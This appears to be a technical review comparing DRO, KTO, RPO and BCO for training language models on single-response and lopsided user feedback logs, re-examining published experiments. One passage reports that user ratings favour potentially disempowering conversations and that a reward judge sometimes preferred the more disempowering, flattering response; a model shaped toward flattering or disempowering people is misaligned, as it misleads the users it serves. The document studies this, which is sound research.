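Learning V from one response per prompt requires many prompts of each kind, and the difficulty has to be visible in the prompt. Differences in approval that come from a user's mood or expertise will act as noise. A subtler problem arises if response quality varies with the kind of question. Suppose an older, weaker model wrote all the logged answers to medical questions. V would be low for medical questions, and DRO would then treat the old model's mediocre answers as about as good as could be expected. Answers from several models to the same question would give a direct way to tell a hard question from a weak model, which one response per prompt does not.

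Training loss is an unreliable guide to when to stop, because a lower loss can mean a worse model. On the easy prompt, even the optimal policy with the exact V* has an average loss of 0.04, because users disagree about the 80% response. A model can reach zero loss by memorizing their individual ratings. A developer should monitor the error on prompts held out of training, and treat a training loss well below the level expected from noise in the ratings as a warning of memorization.

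Richemond and colleagues instead chose their stopping point by win rate. If they used all of UltraFeedback, their smaller model trained for about five passes over it (40,000 steps of 32 examples) and their larger model for about two and a half. With one response per prompt, five passes would give V four chances to recall each rating after first training on it.

### DRO's test data had four responses per prompt

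Richemond and colleagues describe DRO as a method for data with a single response to each prompt, but their experiments used UltraFeedback, which has four. Cui, Yuan and colleagues built that dataset (*UltraFeedback*, 2023) by collecting 63,967 prompts, drawing four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each one, and having GPT-4 score the 255,864 responses. Richemond and colleagues split these into separate examples and note that several examples might share a prompt.

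This makes the value much easier to learn. If the four scores differ, no single V can match them all, so the policy has to fit the differences. Even a network that memorized each prompt's average score would be useful, because each response would then be compared with the other three. Memorizing scores would ruin the baseline if each prompt had only one rating. The comparison between varying values and one value per batch has this weakness too, since even in that shorter run each prompt came up about five times on average.

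Scoring several responses together may also produce better labels. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on detailed scores that GPT-4 gave to four responses at once, and another on overall scores that it gave to one response at a time. On OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, the model trained on detailed scores predicted human preferences 65.2% of the time, and the one trained on overall scores 62.0%. On three other datasets, their accuracies differed by about a percentage point or less. Cui and colleagues suggest that seeing the responses side by side kept GPT-4's standards consistent, although the detailed scores could also have helped by themselves. Users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down don't see other responses to compare.

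DRO-P, the version without a value network, needs a variance that "cannot be estimated from a single sample," as Richemond and colleagues write. They show that with two responses per prompt, replacing the difference in rewards with a record of which response people preferred turns the loss into identity preference optimization (IPO), a squared-loss relative of DPO, but this uses paired preferences instead of single ratings.

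Later work hasn't filled this gap. Ji and colleagues tested DRO on mathematics, but they sampled 20 responses to each problem. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies how to learn to pick a good response from several candidates. Its guarantees assume several responses to each training prompt, and it lists as an open problem which kinds of reward can be learned from one. Picking a response is a different task from training a policy with DRO, so solving that problem would not settle whether DRO can learn a value from one response per prompt, but the question is evidently hard there too.

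### A value that never sees the training ratings

*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this. Its method, A-LoL, needs only one response and one reward for each training example. It adds a small attention layer and a one-layer network to a frozen reference model. The reference model answers a separate set of validation prompts, a classifier or reward model scores those answers, and the added layers learn to predict the scores. A-LoL then uses these predictions as the value estimates for the training prompts.

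Such a value can't memorize the training rewards because it isn't trained on them. A-LoL subtracts it from each reward, discards every example with a negative result, and trains the policy on the rest. On a standard benchmark of helpful and harmless conversation, Baheti and colleagues report an average reward comparable to DPO's, with more stable training. Human judges rated A-LoL's models the most helpful and safe.

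This is encouraging for the idea of predicting a prompt's value from other prompts, but it is weak evidence for DRO, because DRO trains V on the same examples as the policy and learns from bad responses instead of discarding them. A-LoL also needs an automatic way to score new answers, which a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback doesn't provide.

A developer could get the same separation without the scoring by splitting the log into two halves, training a value network on the ratings in each half, and using each network only on the half it hasn't seen. Statisticians call this cross-fitting. The values would stay fixed at the average approval for each kind of prompt instead of moving toward V* with the policy, but in the earlier example that average is almost equal to V* at tau = 1. Cross-fitting prevents a network from returning a memorized rating as the value, but it can't help with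 prompts unlike anything else in the log, or with the medical questions that only the weaker model answered.

### Reward partitioning with a single response

RPO avoids a value network by adding up the recorded responses to each prompt. With only one response, the sum has one term:

estimated Z = reference probability × exp(reward / tau)

estimated V = reward + tau × log(reference probability)

Subtracting this V from the reward cancels the reward, and dividing by tau then removes tau as well:

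target log-ratio = (reward − estimated V) / tau = −log(reference probability)

The policy can reach this target only if its own log-probability is zero, which means a probability of one. The whole loss reduces to

loss = ½ × average of (policy's log-probability)²

RPO would thus train the model to give each logged response a probability of 1, including those that got a thumbs-down. It would push hardest on the responses with the lowest probability under the model, because the gradient grows with the size of the log-probability. DRO's loss leaves the policy undetermined in this setting, whereas RPO's loss leads to this wrong policy.

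The experiments in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* could not have exposed this, since they also used UltraFeedback. One remedy the paper suggests for poor coverage is to learn an approximation of V, which would bring back the network that RPO is meant to eliminate.

### KTO with one response per prompt

KTO doesn't need a second response to any prompt because its reference point is shared across prompts. The policy can still overfit to individual ratings, but KTO has no value network that could also fit those ratings and leave the policy with little training signal.

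Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback by keeping only one response from each preference pair, which halved the data. The table includes AlpacaEval 2 and TyDi QA, a test of question answering in several languages.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TyDi QA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO, both responses | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
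| KTO, one response | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 | 39.7 |

The average hardly changed, mostly because a 6.5-point gain on TyDi QA offset losses elsewhere. If GSM8K had 200 test problems, as the scores suggest, the drop there was seven problems. KTO with half the data still beat DPO by ten points on GSM8K.

They repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the responses. Keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the data, so the full set must have held between three and four examples for each prompt. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's own:

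| Model | Win rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no further training | 52.5% | ±3.7 |
| Mistral's own instruction-tuned version | 62.1% | ±3.1 |
| DPO | 60.0% | ±3.7 |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2% | ±3.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1% | ±3.6 |

KTO trained on one response per prompt scored 3.1 points higher than DPO, but that difference is well within the margin of error, so it is safer to say that KTO did about as well as DPO with little more than a quarter of the data.

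Ethayarajh and colleagues regard OpenAssistant as naturally unpaired, because nobody wrote one response with the other in mind. But a response was marked good because people preferred it to another response to the same prompt, and discarding the other response doesn't change that. As in the UltraFeedback experiment, the marks therefore didn't depend on how easy the prompt was, whereas a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down might.

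UltraFeedback is large enough to test both methods. One training set could contain a single response to each of the 63,967 prompts, and another could contain all four responses to a quarter of the prompts, so both sets would have the same number of examples. Converting scores to thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels with one cutoff for the whole dataset would preserve the difference between easy and hard prompts. Training DRO-V, DRO with a constant V, and KTO on both sets would show how much of the value network's advantage remains when each prompt has only one response. Checking V on held-out prompts after each pass would show when it starts to memorize.

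## Lopsided feedback: many more marks of one kind

A feedback log can be lopsided because it holds many more thumbs-up than thumbs-down, or the reverse. It can also be lopsided because the two kinds of rating fall on different kinds of prompt, or because the users who leave ratings differ from those who don't. KTO's class weights and DRO's value network both handle unequal numbers, and the value network also handles much of the mismatch between prompts. Neither method has any information about the users who leave no ratings.

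Either kind of rating can be the majority in real logs, so a developer has to count the ratings before deciding which kind needs more weight. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that 79.8% of 563,612 ratings on Claude.ai were thumbs-up. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites another deployed system where only 34% of ratings were thumbs-up.

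### KTO's rule for class weights

If a log holds n_D thumbs-up and n_U thumbs-down, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting KTO's two class weights, lambda_D and lambda_U, so that

1 ≤ (lambda_D × n_D) / (lambda_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5

The paper's example has one desirable response for every ten undesirable ones, so it leaves lambda_U at 1 and sets lambda_D between 10 and 15. On a log with 90% thumbs-up, lambda_D stays at 1 and lambda_U goes up instead, to between 6 and 9. For the Claude.ai ratings, lambda_U would be between about 2.6 and 4.

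The range comes from experiments, not theory. It favors good responses, probably because most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a ratio below 1.

The published results support a ratio of 1 better than they support the rest of the range. The Zephyr-SFT training runs on UltraFeedback used equal numbers of good and bad examples and a lambda_U of 1, so the ratio equaled lambda_D.

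| lambda_D | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

A ratio of 1 gave the best GSM8K and BBH scores, and 1.33 gave the best HumanEval score by a small margin. Although 1.33 is inside the recommended range, it did worse on BBH than 0.75, which is outside it. Starting at 1 and adjusting from there seems safer than aiming for the middle of the range.

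### How a constant V does the same job

DRO balances the two kinds of rating without any class weights. Suppose 90% of the ratings in a log are thumbs-up and V is the same number for every prompt. At the first update, the best-fitting V is the average reward, 0.9. A thumbs-up then leaves a gap of +0.1 and a thumbs-down a gap of −0.9. Each thumbs-down counts nine times as much as each thumbs-up, which is also what KTO does with lambda_D at 1 and lambda_U at 9. In both methods the two totals cancel:

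0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

At the first step, any pair of class weights corresponds to some constant V:

V = lambda_U / (lambda_D + lambda_U)

The default weights give a V of 0.5, as in the two-prompt example. Weights of 1 and 6, at the other end of the recommended range for this log, give a V of 0.857, slightly below the average approval.

The two methods differ after the first step. With tau at 1 and V still at 0.9, DRO's examples stop changing the policy at log-ratios of +0.1 and −0.9, while KTO has no such stopping points, whatever its class weights.

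Normalizing the rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as Richemond and colleagues did, would balance the log at the start even with V at zero. On a log with 90% thumbs-up, the rewards become +0.33 and −3, which is again a ratio of 1 to 9. But normalizing also divides the rewards by their standard deviation of 0.3, so a tau of 1 acts like a tau of 0.3 on the original rewards. With 99% thumbs-up, the rewards become +0.1 and −9.95, and one thumbs-down pulls its response toward a probability about 20,000 times lower. On a very lopsided log, a developer should either subtract the mean without scaling the variance, or scale it and raise tau.

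### Discarding 90% of the good responses

Ethayarajh and colleagues used Llama-7B to test how well KTO tolerates unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable responses. They randomly discarded more and more of the desirable responses and kept all the undesirable ones. At the extreme, with 90% of the desirable responses gone, they set lambda_U to 1 and lambda_D to 13.33, a ratio of 1.33 by their rule. KTO still outperformed DPO.

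This shows that class weights can make up for a ratio of 1 to 10. But matching DPO is easy at this size, because in the same paper's earlier comparison of methods, further training on feedback gave models of up to 7 billion parameters virtually no gain over supervised finetuning alone. The test also covers only a shortage of good responses, whereas the Claude.ai log has a shortage of bad ones.

### Discarding 99%

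Guo and colleagues ran a harsher test, again using Pythia-6.9B and Anthropic's conversations. They discarded 99% of either the desired or the undesired responses and compared KTO with PRO, whose penalty strength is alpha. Each method started with the beta that had worked best for it on the full dataset. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred responses.

| Data kept | KTO | PRO, alpha = 2.5 | PRO, alpha = 10 | PRO, alpha = 17.5 | PRO, alpha = 25 |
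|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of desired responses | 22.56% | 5.57% | 35.24% | 57.21% | 52.02% |
| 1% of undesired responses | 48.33% | 48.87% | 50.64% | 47.83% | 47.94% |

When the training data had few good responses, models trained with KTO or the default version of PRO produced repeated, meaningless tokens. Missing class weights don't explain KTO's failure, because Guo and colleagues gave good and bad examples equal total weight in both methods. This ratio of 1 is within the recommended range.

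One likely contributor is that class weights balance the whole dataset but not each update. With 1 good response per 100 bad ones and batches of 64 examples, about 53% of randomly drawn batches would contain no good response, so every example in them would lower the probability of its response. The next good response, with a weight of 100, then has to offset those decreases in a single update. When bad responses are rare, batches without one only raise probabilities, which amounts to imitating good answers. This is much less dangerous, and both methods handled it without retuning.

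Raising beta tenfold and then a hundredfold did not fix the failure, but raising alpha did. In PRO, both beta and alpha affect the log-ratio at which an example stops pushing. At the beta of 0.003 used here, a thumbs-down example stops at about −282 when alpha is 2.5 and at about −38 when alpha is 17.5. Raising beta tenfold with alpha still at 2.5 moves the stopping point even closer, to about −28, so the stopping point alone can't explain why only alpha helped. Alpha also changes the force that pulls a response back after other examples have pushed it too far. This force is at most alpha times the push from the response's own rating, whatever the value of beta. Guo and colleagues give essentially this explanation.

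The discarded 99% of good responses may still have been useful, even though PRO scored higher without them (57.21%) than on the full dataset (53.37%), because the earlier supervised finetuning had probably taught the model from many of them. The comparison with KTO is uneven because Guo and colleagues tuned alpha on the results in the table, while KTO has no equivalent setting and they report no attempt to tune its low learning rate. I read the test as good evidence that class weights alone can fail at 1 to 100, but as weak evidence about how well a carefully tuned KTO would do.

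Richemond and colleagues report no test of DRO on lopsided data, and no later test appears to have been published. Their comparison with KTO couldn't test this because they labelled a response good for KTO if its score was above its batch average, which keeps the two kinds of label from becoming very unequal. They also used no class weights.

In theory, DRO should handle a shortage of good responses better than KTO. On a log with 1% thumbs-up, a constant V of about 0.01 leaves each thumbs-down with a gap of only −0.01, so at a tau of 1 the loss stops lowering that response's probability after a very small drop. The rare thumbs-up would be a bigger concern, since each one has a gap of +0.99 and a squared loss doesn't limit its effect. Repeating the Pythia experiment with DRO-V would test this with little compute.

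### When good and bad marks fall on different prompts

Random discarding leaves the mix of prompts unchanged, but real users don't give thumbs-up and thumbs-down at random. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well and codes badly, which will get most of its thumbs-up on writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down on coding prompts.

Suppose writing makes up 80% of the rated prompts, with 98% approval, and coding makes up 20%, with 58% approval, so overall approval is 90%. The table shows the average push on a logged response before the first update, with KTO's pushes rescaled to match DRO's.

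| Kind of prompt | KTO, default weights (V = 0.5) | KTO, balanced weights (V = 0.9) | DRO, V fitted to each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.48 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Coding | +0.08 | −0.32 | 0 |

Balanced class weights make the pushes cancel across the whole log, but not within either kind of prompt. In this example, they make coding worse. The logged coding answers gain a little probability as a group with default weights but lose probability with balanced weights, even though most users liked them. This is the same problem as with the easy and hard prompts, and no choice of two class weights solves it.

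BCO solves it by giving each thumbs-down example its own weight. It trains a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the rating was a thumbs-up, then sets

weight of a thumbs-down = predicted chance of thumbs-up / predicted chance of thumbs-down

In the example, a thumbs-down on a writing prompt gets a weight of 0.98 / 0.02 = 49, and one on a coding prompt gets 0.58 / 0.42 = 1.38. The 2% of writing ratings that are negative now count as much in total as the 98% that are positive, and the coding ratings balance too. The average push is zero for both kinds of prompt, as it is with a fitted V.

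BCO uses the same delta for every prompt, but its classifier serves the same purpose as a value network by learning the approval rate to expect on a prompt. At the first step, it sets the same ratio between thumbs-up and thumbs-down as DRO would. The classifier takes far less compute than DRO-V's second language model because it is a frozen text-embedding model with 137 million parameters and a set of logistic regressions on top.

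The two methods emphasize different prompts. BCO reweights the thumbs-down to match the mix of prompts in the thumbs-up, so coding gets 13% of the total training weight even though it accounts for 84% of the thumbs-down. In DRO with a fitted V, coding gets about 76% of the total push at the first step, because ratings there are harder to predict. A developer who wants to fix the coding answers would probably prefer DRO.

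BCO's weights are also sensitive to small errors. If the classifier predicts 99% approval for writing instead of 98%, the weight on a thumbs-down rises from 49 to 99. The same error in V changes every gap by only 0.01. This may be why Jung and colleagues average eight classifiers trained on different parts of the data. On gpt-3.5-turbo's responses, reweighting with one classifier added less than a point to the win rate, while using eight added 2.4 points.

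BCO's formula overcorrects when a log has many more ratings of one kind than the other. Its derivation assumes equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and its loss averages each kind separately. On the writing and coding log, the separate averages already correct for the 9-to-1 imbalance, and the classifier's odds correct for it again, so the thumbs-down get nine times too much weight. The developer can divide the weights by nine, train the classifier on equal numbers of each rating, or take one average over the whole log.

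### How well BCO's reweighting works

Jung and colleagues first tested the reweighting on an artificial mismatch. They took good responses from UltraFeedback's ShareGPT chat prompts and bad responses from its FLAN language tasks, and varied the share of the data in which a prompt came with both a good and a bad response. When that share was 25%, KTO and BCO without reweighting both left StableLM-2-1.6B worse at FLAN tasks than before training. BCO with reweighting performed better than the starting model at every share tested.

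That result is what the table of pushes predicts, since most of the marks on FLAN prompts were bad.

Jung and colleagues' second test was closer to real use. They took the UltraFeedback responses of one model at a time and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat-style prompts had a fairly even mix of the two, while question-answering and FLAN prompts had far fewer thumbs-up. Reweighting helped in all six combinations of two base models and three sources of responses. KTO failed to improve StableLM with two of the three response sources, and they suggest that KTO may need a stronger base model when prompts are mismatched.

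Reweighting clearly helped BCO, but KTO's failures are less conclusive because every method used a learning rate of 1 × 10^−6, a fifth of the starting value recommended for KTO. The exact form of the weights may not matter much. A variant that used the classifier's uncertainty as the weight, which can never become very large, also beat both KTO and unreweighted BCO. Another variant, which reweighted the thumbs-up to match the thumbs-down, was the best of all on Llama-2-7b-chat's responses but worse than no reweighting on gpt-3.5-turbo's.

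### Who leaves a rating

Users are more likely to rate a reply when it delights them or, more often, when something goes wrong. Morandi and Viswanathan describe such ratings as missing not at random, meaning that a reply's quality affects whether anyone rates it. For the system with 34% positive ratings, they cite an estimated true quality of 83%. This gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. The 83% comes from a statistical correction rather than a direct measurement.

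If dissatisfied users are 9.5 times as likely to rate on every prompt, the direction of the first update survives. Balanced class weights and a fitted V both absorb the extra thumbs-down, and better responses still gain on worse ones. The trouble comes later, because DRO trains toward targets that depend on the observed approval rates:

| Prompt | True approval of its two responses | Observed approval | True difference | Observed difference |
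|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% and 80% | 100% and 30% | 20 points | 70 points |
| Hard | 20% and 0% | 3% and 0% | 20 points | 3 points |

DRO would therefore change the model too much on easy prompts and too little on hard ones. Multiplying the loss of every thumbs-up by 9.5 would restore the true rates, and V would then settle near the true average by itself. KTO has no value targets that the imbalance could distort.

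Users may also rate some subjects more than others. If coding users in the earlier example became five times as likely to rate, regardless of whether they liked the answer, overall approval in the log would fall from 90% to 76%. A shared baseline would move with it, even though nobody's opinion had changed. A value fitted to each kind of prompt would stay at 98% for writing and 58% for coding. A prompt-dependent baseline has this advantage without requiring anyone to know how often users rate.

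Correcting for dissatisfaction requires information about users' rating habits that the log doesn't contain. A log with few thumbs-up could come from a poor model or from satisfied users who don't click. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased ratings on UltraFeedback, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth, and grouped the prompts by topic. Without outside information about rating habits, their statistical models missed the true average quality by 22 to 33 percentage points. With rough prior estimates of how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them, the best model came within 4 to 13 points, while the plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43.

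They argue that an operator can get both of these estimates from any feedback channel. I doubt this is enough in general, because the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on how good the model is as well as on who clicks. Asking a random sample of users for a rating would give more direct estimates. The experiment also simulates the bias, so it measures how well the correction works but can't show how biased real users are.

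### What the marks reward

The Claude.ai data are biased in a different way. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave a user with distorted beliefs, or in which a user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. In ratings from late 2024 to late 2025, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up more often than average. Users choose whether to rate, so this may not hold for all users, but a developer would train on these ratings.

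A prompt-dependent baseline would remove part of this bias. If people who ask for validation approve of nearly any answer, V will be high on their prompts and a thumbs-up there will count for little. But if they approve of flattering answers more than frank ones, the baseline can't correct for that, because it is the same for every response to a given prompt. Sharma and colleagues also found signs of this kind of bias. On synthetic prompts, a model trained to judge helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes preferred the more disempowering response.

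Accidental clicks also matter more in a lopsided log. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied and 2% of all users click the wrong thumb. About 0.2% of the thumbs-up would be mistakes, compared with about 16% of the thumbs-down. Class weights and V both give each thumbs-down roughly eight times the weight of a thumbs-up, so they amplify the less reliable ratings. KTO's curve limits the damage, unlike DRO's squared loss.

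Researchers disagree about how noisy user feedback is, though the recent evidence concerns users' written chat comments, not thumbs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls such comments noisy as a learning signal. Its annotators labelled 443 user turns in 109 conversations. Five turns fit more than one feedback category, such as praise followed by a complaint, which a single thumb couldn't express.

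In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that much of the apparent noise comes from how researchers evaluate models. They had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the user's problem significantly more often, but when the fix was possible only with the feedback, language-model judges frequently preferred the answer that was still wrong. If thumbs carry similar information, a win rate from such a judge could understate what a model has learned from them, whichever baseline was used in training.

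## What the direct comparisons show

DRO-V beat KTO in the paper that introduced DRO-V, clearly on a small model and more narrowly on a larger one. Two later papers also trained models with both methods. In one, which used math problems, DRO beat KTO with two base models and roughly tied with it on a third. The other paper doesn't compare the methods directly, and its indirect figures are too inconsistent to rank them. None of the three papers used real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and all three ran KTO outside its recommended settings.

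### The original experiment

Richemond and colleagues trained two T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. Both had already been finetuned with FLAN, Google's recipe for instruction finetuning. They used PaLM 2 to pick the more helpful of two responses to each test prompt. Each win rate is an average over five sets of 1,000 prompts.

| Comparison | 770 million | 3 billion |
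|---|---|---|
| DRO-V over the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO over the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V over KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

The standard deviation across the five sets is about one point, so chance in the choice of test prompts can't explain the results. This figure doesn't measure chance in training, because the paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds.

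PaLM 2's judgments in the three rows are also fairly consistent with each other, whatever criteria they reflect. At the smaller size, DRO-V's win rate of 78.9% means odds of 3.74 to 1, and KTO's 67.5% means 2.08 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, dividing the first by the second gives odds of 1.80 to 1 that DRO-V beats KTO, or a win rate of 64.3%, and the measured rate was 63.4%. At the larger size, the same calculation predicts 55.1%, and the measured rate was 57.5%.

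DRO-V's lead over KTO was smaller with the larger model. KTO's win rate against the starting model was 10.7 points higher at the larger size, while DRO-V's was only 2.6 points higher. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger models also trained for half as many steps. Still, KTO's developers saw its advantages over DPO mostly in larger models, so a test that stops at 3 billion parameters may understate how well KTO can perform.

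### Scores for one method, labels for the other

The two methods were trained on different feedback. DRO-V used UltraFeedback's numerical scores, while KTO needs good and bad labels, so Richemond and colleagues labelled a response good if its score was above the average of its batch. A response far above the average and one barely above it therefore had the same label in KTO's training data but different scores in DRO-V's.

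The moving cutoff also added noise. The scores had a variance of one, so the average of a batch of 32 varies with a standard deviation of about 0.18. A response 0.1 above the overall average would get a bad label in roughly 29% of batches. Since the model trained on the same responses several times, a response could have a good label in one pass and a bad one in the next.

The labels were more realistic in one respect than the split preference pairs in KTO's own experiments. Because a whole batch shared one cutoff, easy prompts got mostly good labels and hard prompts got mostly bad ones, as may happen with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Unlike KTO, DRO-V had a way to correct for this.

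These results don't show how much of DRO-V's lead came from its baseline and how much from its richer data. Training DRO-V on KTO's labels would have separated the two effects, but Richemond and colleagues report no such run. Their experiment supports DRO-V for graded feedback, but is suggestive at best for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

### How well each method was tuned

They tried three regularization strengths for each method on the smaller model and measured win rates over the starting model:

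| Strength (tau or beta) | DRO-V | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 | 78.9% | 61.9% |
| 5.0 | 76.6% | 67.5% |

The comparison used KTO's best value, 5.0, which was the highest value tested and ten times the top of the range that KTO's developers recommend. A better value may lie above 5.0 or between 1.0 and 5.0, where no values were tested.

A beta of 5 makes KTO very conservative. An example keeps only about 1/38 of its effect once its log-ratio is 1 away from z0. At the default beta of 0.1, the same drop requires a distance of 50. DRO-V at tau = 1 is similarly conservative, because rewards with a variance of one mostly give target log-ratios no larger than about 1 or 2. Both methods may have done best when they kept these small models close to their starting points. If so, the unusual beta of 5.0 was roughly right for KTO, and a finer search might have gained little.

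The learning rate is a bigger worry, because it is KTO's most sensitive setting and Richemond and colleagues report a sweep of it only for DRO-V. Their default of 1 × 10^−4 was close to ideal for DRO-V. It can't be compared directly with the 5 × 10^−6 recommended for KTO, which assumes a different optimizer and different models. Changing the rate for both of DRO-V's networks moved its win rate by as much as 5.2 points. A similar loss for KTO would account for all of the 3.3-point gap between the two methods' win rates against the starting model at 3 billion parameters, but less than half of the 11.4-point gap at 770 million.

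Some choices favored KTO. Its strength (beta) was the best of three tried, while DRO-V ran at a default of 1.0 chosen without a search. This gave KTO no advantage in the end, because 1.0 was also DRO-V's best value. DRO-V at its worst strength (70.5%) still did better than KTO at its best (67.5%), so the choice of beta is unlikely to explain the result on the smaller model. The runs on the larger model used the same strengths without a new search.

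### What the judge may have preferred

Richemond and colleagues print a few responses from the 3-billion-parameter models and describe DRO-V's as slightly more helpful and focused. Asked to list the parts of an Ethernet cable, the DRO-V model gives a numbered list of about 150 words, and the KTO model gives a paragraph of about 85. The DRO-V response wrongly describes the wires as insulators that keep signals from being transmitted, and the KTO response wrongly describes copper as insulating the wires. PaLM 2 was thus often choosing between two flawed answers, and layout and length can easily determine such a choice.

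Language-model judges often favor longer responses, and the paper reports neither average lengths nor a correction for length. It also doesn't mention swapping the order of the two responses, a common precaution against judges that favor whichever comes first, though order should matter little if each method appeared first equally often. Length would matter more if DRO-V's responses were consistently longer, but a few examples can't establish that they were.

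Checkpoint selection is a smaller concern. Picking the best of 10 or 20 checkpoints by win rate over the starting model slightly inflates both methods' scores in the first two rows of the results. The direct comparison is less affected because its results weren't used to pick the checkpoints.

### A rerun that ranks neither

*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* reran DRO and KTO as baselines for RPO, which replaces the value network with a sum over recorded responses. The paper's first version used Flan-T5 models of three sizes and followed the DRO experiment closely, with the same dataset and normalized scores. It reports how often RPO beat each method, but not how often DRO beat KTO.

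A third method can still give a rough ranking, since the weaker baseline should lose to it more often. But the paper's two judges disagreed at the larger sizes. These are RPO's win rates on the largest Flan-T5 model:

| Judge | RPO over KTO | RPO over DRO | Implied win rate, DRO over KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 93.62% | 83.19% | 75% |
| Llama | 61.18% | 67.15% | 44% |

The last column uses the same odds calculation as before. DRO looks far better than KTO when Mistral is the judge, and somewhat worse when Llama is.

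With Mistral as the judge, RPO also beat DRO about as often as it beat the starting model, so DRO training had apparently barely improved the model. In the original experiment, DRO-V beat its starting model 81.5% of the time, using a model nearly the same size as the rerun's. The rerun's version of DRO may not have trained properly, or Mistral's judgments may not have detected the improvement. Either way, RPO's large margin over DRO is poor evidence against a learned value baseline.

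### The later version, with newer models

A revision of the paper adds Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. These models are decoder-only, like nearly all current chatbots, whereas T5 has a separate encoder to read the prompt. The judges are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives RPO's win rates as judged by GPT-4o, on held-out UltraFeedback prompts and on AlpacaEval. A lower number means that the baseline did better against RPO.

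| Model | UltraFeedback: supervised | KTO | DRO | AlpacaEval: supervised | KTO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | 81.4 | 83.1 | 84.5 | 61.4 | 55.9 | 52.8 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 85.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 58.4 | 54.7 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 86.2 | 92.7 | 85.1 | 70.9 | 59.8 | 56.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 77.6 | 61.5 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
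| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 79.5 | 63.0 | 58.7 |

DRO looks better than KTO in almost every comparison. On UltraFeedback it did better with five of the six models, though usually by about a point. The revision also tests three benchmarks besides AlpacaEval, and DRO lost to RPO less often than KTO did in all 48 combinations of model, benchmark and judge. DRO's implied win rate over KTO in those tests is 52% to 56%.

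The two halves of the table conflict, which weakens these numbers as indirect evidence. On UltraFeedback, KTO did worse than the supervised baseline with all six models, and DRO did worse with five. On AlpacaEval, both did much better than that baseline. If both results are right, training on UltraFeedback helped on unfamiliar prompts and slightly hurt on familiar ones, which is the reverse of what usually happens.

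It is unclear which model served as the supervised baseline. The revision lists it among the methods trained on UltraFeedback, so it may be stronger than the original starting model. That could explain why KTO and DRO failed to beat it on UltraFeedback, but it would not explain their large lead on AlpacaEval.

Other results in the revision are just as strange. With GPT-4o as the judge, discarding a quarter of the responses to each prompt raised RPO's win rate over the supervised baseline for every model, and so did adding a little random noise to the rewards. The paper describes both changes as harmful. For GSM8K, where each problem has a known correct answer, it reports the judges' preferences instead of the share of problems solved. It also describes DRO as less consistent on reasoning, although DRO came closer to RPO on GSM8K than on any other benchmark.

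### What imitation explains

One test in the revision helps explain RPO's large margins. It keeps only 25% of the responses to each prompt, or one response for UltraFeedback. RPO then simply imitates that response, whatever its rating. The resulting models still beat the supervised baseline 78% to 86% of the time with GPT-4o as judge, only three or four percentage points less than with all the responses.

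If the code follows the published formula, most of RPO's margin on UltraFeedback comes from copying stronger models' responses, not from the ratings. RPO's win rates over KTO and DRO would then largely measure how much those methods copied, which is not the purpose of either baseline.

The text-overlap scores have the same weakness. The revision compares each model's response with a top-rated response from UltraFeedback, using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, and ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words the two texts share. DRO scored higher than KTO on both measures with all six models:

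| Model | BERTScore: KTO | BERTScore: DRO | ROUGE-L: KTO | ROUGE-L: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | 0.850 | 0.856 | 0.237 | 0.252 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.840 | 0.859 | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 0.788 | 0.854 | 0.248 | 0.250 |
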